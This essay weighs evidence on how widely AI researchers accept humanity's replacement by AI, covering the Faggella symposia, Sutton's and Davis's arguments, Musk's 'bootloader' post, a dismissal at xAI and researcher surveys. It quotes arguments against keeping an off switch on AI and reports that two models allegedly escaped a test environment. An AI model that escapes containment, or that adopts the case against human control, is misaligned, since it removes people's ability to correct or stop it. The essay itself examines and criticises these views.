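Wired and Vox each sent a reporter to one event, and neither event has a second independent account. Some facts are still secure enough. Faggella held both symposia, people attended, and the named speakers are not known to have disputed their quotes. Carson could easily have objected if Samuel had misquoted him. The account of the researcher on the balcony is harder to check. Outsiders cannot ask him whether he was joking, and his employer may not be one of the three companies Samuel lists. Samuel's report is good reason to believe that the conversation took place, and therefore that at least one researcher at a major AI company will say such a thing over drinks.

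A report from the event can't establish how many other AI researchers would accept human extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers and 1 in 200 would accept it. That would be 50 people, about twice as many as went to the balcony. If half of the researchers would accept it, the number would be 5,000, but the gathering on the balcony might have looked the same. Faggella invited people to an event about replacing humanity, so a reporter who attended was quite likely to meet someone who favoured it, whether the view was rare or common. Meeting such a person therefore does little to show which estimate is closer.

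The same difficulty affects Samuel's suggestion that successionism is spreading beyond Silicon Valley. Her evidence from New York is an event with the same organiser and title as the one in San Francisco three months earlier. It shows that the organiser could find an audience in a second city, but some of the guests may have attended both events, and some of those in New York worked for companies headquartered in the San Francisco area. Her evidence is somewhat better for the movement's influence than for its numbers, because a few people in the right think tanks could affect policy even if hardly anyone shared their opinions. She would still need to connect the guests' views to something their think tanks had recommended.

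### Faggella's response

Faggella has no known reply to the coverage of either event. He may have responded on social media or in a talk that drew little notice, so the lack of a known reply does not show that he accepted what the outlets wrote. He made his comments to Wired before its article was published, so they were not a response to it.

The closest substitute is Faggella's own programme, The Trajectory, which has at least eleven episodes on the governance of AGI. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed how to avoid AI that nobody can control. In another, Irakli Beridze, who directs a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, considered whether the UN could help. These interviews make it more credible that the call to slow down, which most retellings dropped, was sincere. But the programme also includes an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees titled "If They're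 Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A reporter could find plenty of material there to portray Faggella as an advocate of either caution or human replacement.

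## What the event was taken to show about people who build AI

Samuel and other commentators have taken the two symposia as signs that many people who build AI would accept, or even welcome, being replaced by it. Faggella chose the guests, so the guest lists cannot establish how common that view is. Evidence from outside his events includes public statements by well-known figures, a dismissal at Musk's AI company xAI, an open letter from laboratory staff, and surveys of researchers on related subjects.

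### The "cheerful apocalyptics"

In autumn 2025 David A. Price published an essay in the Wall Street Journal about people in AI who are untroubled that machines might displace humanity. He called them "cheerful apocalyptics". Extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* show that he considered their view niche in the AI world but held by some influential people.

Price's most eminent example was Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding good results). Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, in March 2025. He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price then asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually.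 If people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought their extinction would be OK.

Sutton gave this answer under his own name to a direct question, so it is better evidence than anything Samuel heard on the balcony. But the answer is conditional, and someone could accept it while believing the condition will never be met. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes less guarded remarks he made in July 2023, that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He said this a year before Faggella's first Worthy Successor interview, so the view was circulating among leading researchers independently of Faggella.

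The comparison with children is less persuasive than it sounds. Parents give up control gradually, as they see what sort of adult their child is becoming, and the law can still restrain that adult if the parents misjudged. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a superintelligence or means of restraining one. Parents who expect their children to outlive them also haven't agreed to be killed by them. Sutton has a stronger argument if he means only that it would be hard to justify keeping an off switch for a conscious being forever. That would be a reason to share the world with such beings, or not to make them.

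Landymore notes that Sutton does not run a big technology firm or design its models. To learn how common the view is among people who do such work, Price spoke to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it. Lanier had heard the idea at AI conferences that having children makes people too loyal to their own species. He told Price that AI researchers often talked this way over dinner and at parties.

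He also said that few people actually believe this, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". This is compatible with his other remark if a few believers talk about it a lot, or if many researchers enjoy arguing for a position they don't hold. Lanier's judgement that there are few believers is more credible because he is an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley and could easily have claimed there were many. His claim about their influence is harder to assess, because neither Slashdot nor Landymore quotes him naming any of them.

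Price accused the cheerful apocalyptics of a version of "might makes right". The charge fits Page, who by Price's account wanted to let the best minds win, better than it fits Faggella. Faggella told the Journal that "opposable thumbs" would not hold all moral value until the end of the universe, but he also fears a machine that is powerful and worthless. He is still open to the charge because he defines a worthy successor so that its moral value seems to follow from its capability.

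The position of one San Francisco speaker, Ginevra Davis, also became clearer in March 2026, when Arena Magazine published her essay *The Silicon Man*. It begins with a 2014 post in which Musk hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for something else. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome human extinction. She quotes Davis as writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans exist as "an intermediary step".

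This goes well beyond what the outlets reported of Davis's talk nine months earlier, and it suggests that Faggella was not the only speaker who thought humanity might rightly give way. The argument has an obvious gap, since evolution has no intentions and a species' ability to mine silicon does not make mining it the species' purpose. Because the argument comes from an essayist, it also adds nothing to what is known about engineers.

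### Musk and the biological bootloader

In 2014, Musk worried that humanity would serve as a bootloader for machine intelligence. His post of 5 October 2026, about spreading superintelligence to the stars, treated that role as a success. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the post as recasting his old warning and says he still voices concern about AI safety.

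In late September President Trump issued an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that Musk announced on 4 October that he preferred the new term and would rename one of his companies to match. The bootloader post followed within a day. In the copy Torres reproduces, Musk was responding to a user who had pointed out that he "was calling it SI in 2014". He was reviving an old phrase in an exchange about vocabulary, so the post is weak evidence of a considered position on the fate of humanity.

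Many people took it as one anyway. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk was claiming that people are building a successor species. Teslo wrote more cautiously that Musk seemed to have made peace with the possibility.

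In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) repeats with approval Marcus's argument that "bootloaders exist to be replaced". A bootloader hands control of the computer to the operating system, but it isn't quite replaced, because it stays in storage and runs again the next time the machine starts. If Musk meant the comparison exactly, it implies that people would lose control of the future, but not necessarily that they would die. That is still a large concession from someone who says he fell out with Page over the same subject.

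Other statements by Musk from 2026 support a milder reading. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* quotes him saying that the company's mission is to extend "consciousness and life as we know it" to the stars, and life as we know it presumably includes people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in July he wanted competitors to check one another's most advanced models before release. Neither statement rules out the harsher reading, because Faggella also wants caution on the way to a successor. The bootloader post shows at most that Musk can now describe a future led by machines as a success.

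### A dismissal and an open letter

By contrast, Musk had previously fired one of his employees at xAI, Michael Druggan, soon after learning that he had welcomed such a future in a post on X. Druggan argued that people should build a superintelligence as a "worthy successor". Torres reports that he also considered that this successor might destroy humanity and use the atoms in human bodies to build data centres, and thought people should "accept that fate".

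The post by Druggan that Torres links to dates from 11 February 2025, four months before the San Francisco symposium, according to the time that X encodes in the post's identification number. Druggan may have taken the phrase from Faggella, who had been using it since at least July 2024. Torres gives no date for the dismissal and does not connect it with either symposium.

The episode confirms that at least one person at a leading AI company held the view in an extreme form. It also shows that the company's owner would not tolerate it in public, though it is unclear whether he objected to the opinion or to the embarrassment. Either way, any colleague who agreed with Druggan now had a good reason to keep quiet. This partly supports Faggella's complaint that incentives at the laboratories prevent people from discussing the end of humanity. It also means that the scarcity of such posts is weak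 evidence of how many employees would agree with them.

Far more employees have called for caution. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that his company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

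Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, warned in September that "most people could die" and said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. Someone who was happy about that outcome would not talk or act this way.

The letter is less decisive than it seems from the number of signatures. Faggella wants AI to slow down, so a successionist like him could have signed it in good conscience. Someone who keeps working at an AI company while believing there is a 10% risk of extinction has also accepted that risk on behalf of everyone else, even if they hope to reduce it from inside. But accepting a risk of extinction for the sake of something else, or because others will go ahead anyway, is different from thinking that extinction would be fine.

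### The missing survey

No published survey of a representative sample of AI researchers appears to have measured how many would accept humanity's replacement.

The surveys that come closest are about risk. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted by IFLScience. A majority put the chance at 5% or more, TIME (2024) reports. The answers show how likely researchers think this outcome is, but not whether they would welcome it. The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, and someone who welcomed a worthy successor might not count handing over to it as disempowerment.

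A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the results suggest they are not. People who think a disaster very unlikely do not worry about it much, however bad they think it would be, so the results do not show that the researchers are indifferent to human survival.

A claim nevertheless circulates online that around 10% of people in AI research would be fine with AI wiping out humanity. In the forum post *Company worker terminated after controversial social media post about AI replacing humans*, an anonymous user claims to have read this figure but gives no source. It can't be treated as an estimate without knowing who asked the question, who was asked, and how it was worded.

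A good survey would need to be anonymous, given what happened to Druggan. It would also have to distinguish several opinions that are easily confused: that people should merge with machines, that AIs should govern while people live on, that extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, and that people should work to bring it about. Even then, small percentages would be hard to trust. If 2% of researchers accepted extinction and 3% of the rest ticked the box by mistake or as a joke, the result would be about 5%, and more than half of those people would have been counted in error.

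### A growing movement or a wider one

Vox published the most influential case for treating the symposia as a warning. In it, Samuel argues that successionism has been spreading among technologists for a decade and that its supporters are building political power with links to the authoritarian right. As evidence of this power, she cites several technology billionaires' desire to escape democratic control, some through space colonies and others through corporate-run cities.

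Wanting to escape a government is different from wanting to end the species, and people who found cities usually intend to live in them. Samuel cites Musk as someone who wants space colonies, but elsewhere in the article she says he probably belongs, or used to belong, with the transhumanists. Her claim that the movement is growing is also hard to check. Page, Sutton and Verdon had all expressed such views by 2023, and more reporters have written about them since. Without an earlier count, it is hard to tell whether the movement is growing or just getting more attention.

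She answers successionism with a new humanism. She thinks defending human beings exactly as they are cannot work, because humans have always been changing; farming, for example, reshaped our jaws. She concludes that people should decide which changes they want, and that they need not justify their existence from a cosmic point of view, since "we're valuable to us".

A successionist could reply that every group is valuable to itself, and that this has never been a good reason to ignore outsiders. If AIs become conscious, they will be valuable to themselves too. This is a fair reply, but it supports giving AIs a place in the world, which Samuel could accept without giving up ours. A defender of Faggella would add that the Worthy Successor project is about what kind of process should shape the future and does not assume that people must vanish. The range of guests on his programme fits this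 description, but he himself expects humanity to "fade out".

Torres argues that Samuel's label understates the problem because it leaves out the many technologists who hope to become posthuman themselves. Altman, for example, has said that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for later digitisation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

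Torres spent ten years as an active member of the movement and knows its literature well. But neither man's words express a wish for other people to disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out, and attributes that view to him by adding a prediction that posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans. Amodei may not share that prediction. A man who wants his brain preserved is trying not to die, so that wish is an odd basis for calling him a pro-extinctionist.

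Torres also fears that companies will use concern for the welfare of AI systems as an excuse to neglect human needs, and cites Anthropic's rule against abusing its models. This could happen, but people can care about the welfare of AI systems without wanting them to replace humans, just as people who campaign against cruelty to animals rarely want animals to replace humans.

Torres and Lanier seem to disagree about how common the view is. Torres calls it pervasive in Silicon Valley, while Lanier says few people hold it. Much of the disagreement arises because they are counting different people. Torres includes anyone whose hopes for technology would, on Torres's prediction, lead to the end of the biological species. Lanier was talking about people who think humans should get out of the way.

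### Comfort and resignation

In October 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offered a psychological explanation for the appeal of the idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir. He argued that people who build advanced AI want to think of themselves as good, but many also believe their work could kill everyone. The idea removes this tension by making the builder a hero and the future good whatever happens to people. Kulveit thinks ideas that relieve a common tension tend to spread whether or not they are true. He adds that AI systems may help spread milder versions of this one, since a chatbot that presents itself as a conscious partner encourages users to take its side.

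This is a plausible account of why the view might appeal to someone at a laboratory, and it would explain why the researcher on the balcony was cheerful, but it does not show whether the view is correct. One could as easily say that people believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret, and they would rightly answer that their arguments should still be considered. Kulveit responds that questions about ultimate value and the distant future are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so it is worth asking what else attracts them to this one. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to clever people who want humans to remain in charge forever.

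Kulveit's explanation also fits some of the known cases badly. Faggella studies how companies use AI and Davis writes essays, so neither has guilt about building AI to relieve. Hubinger works at an AI laboratory, but he seems to accept the tension between building AI and fearing it openly. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI and fear it than among people with similar philosophical opinions and other jobs, but nobody has published the figures that would test this.

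In November 2026, after three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo wrote about a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and that an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, would permanently rule people. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying. Teslo reports that many people she met regard such a "handover" as one of the better possibilities. She overheard some who would accept human extinction if something better followed, but she does not think successionism is popular or common, and says most people there want humanity to survive.

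Her evidence is a newcomer's conversations, and she may have met an unusual set of people. It is still valuable because she was not at an event that selected guests for an interest in replacing humanity. It also matters because what she heard does not fit the story that AI builders are eager for their own extinction, since the man at the laboratory expected to lose something he wanted to keep.

Supporters of a handover have a better case than Teslo's word "dystopia" suggests. The writer Scott Alexander, whom she quotes, would give a godlike AI control only after people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Under such an AI they might live long and happy lives, and most people already leave most decisions about their society to others. Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish that an AI was that trustworthy. Despain Zhou (2026) raises the question of consent in *Spitting in the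 Face of Glaude*, which considers Musk's post alongside essays by Alexander and Amodei and responds to their overall direction with "I do not consent".

A handover would satisfy part of Faggella's definition, since an AI would steer the future in humanity's place. But Alexander wants the AI to be aligned before anyone trusts it with people's lives, while Faggella wants a successor to pursue forms of value that may have nothing to do with people. A builder could work towards Alexander's goal and end up with Faggella's successor, particularly if he believes that AI development can't be stopped. That belief is convenient for someone who is paid to continue, and the 1,100 employees who had signed the letter on pacing four months earlier evidently did not share it.
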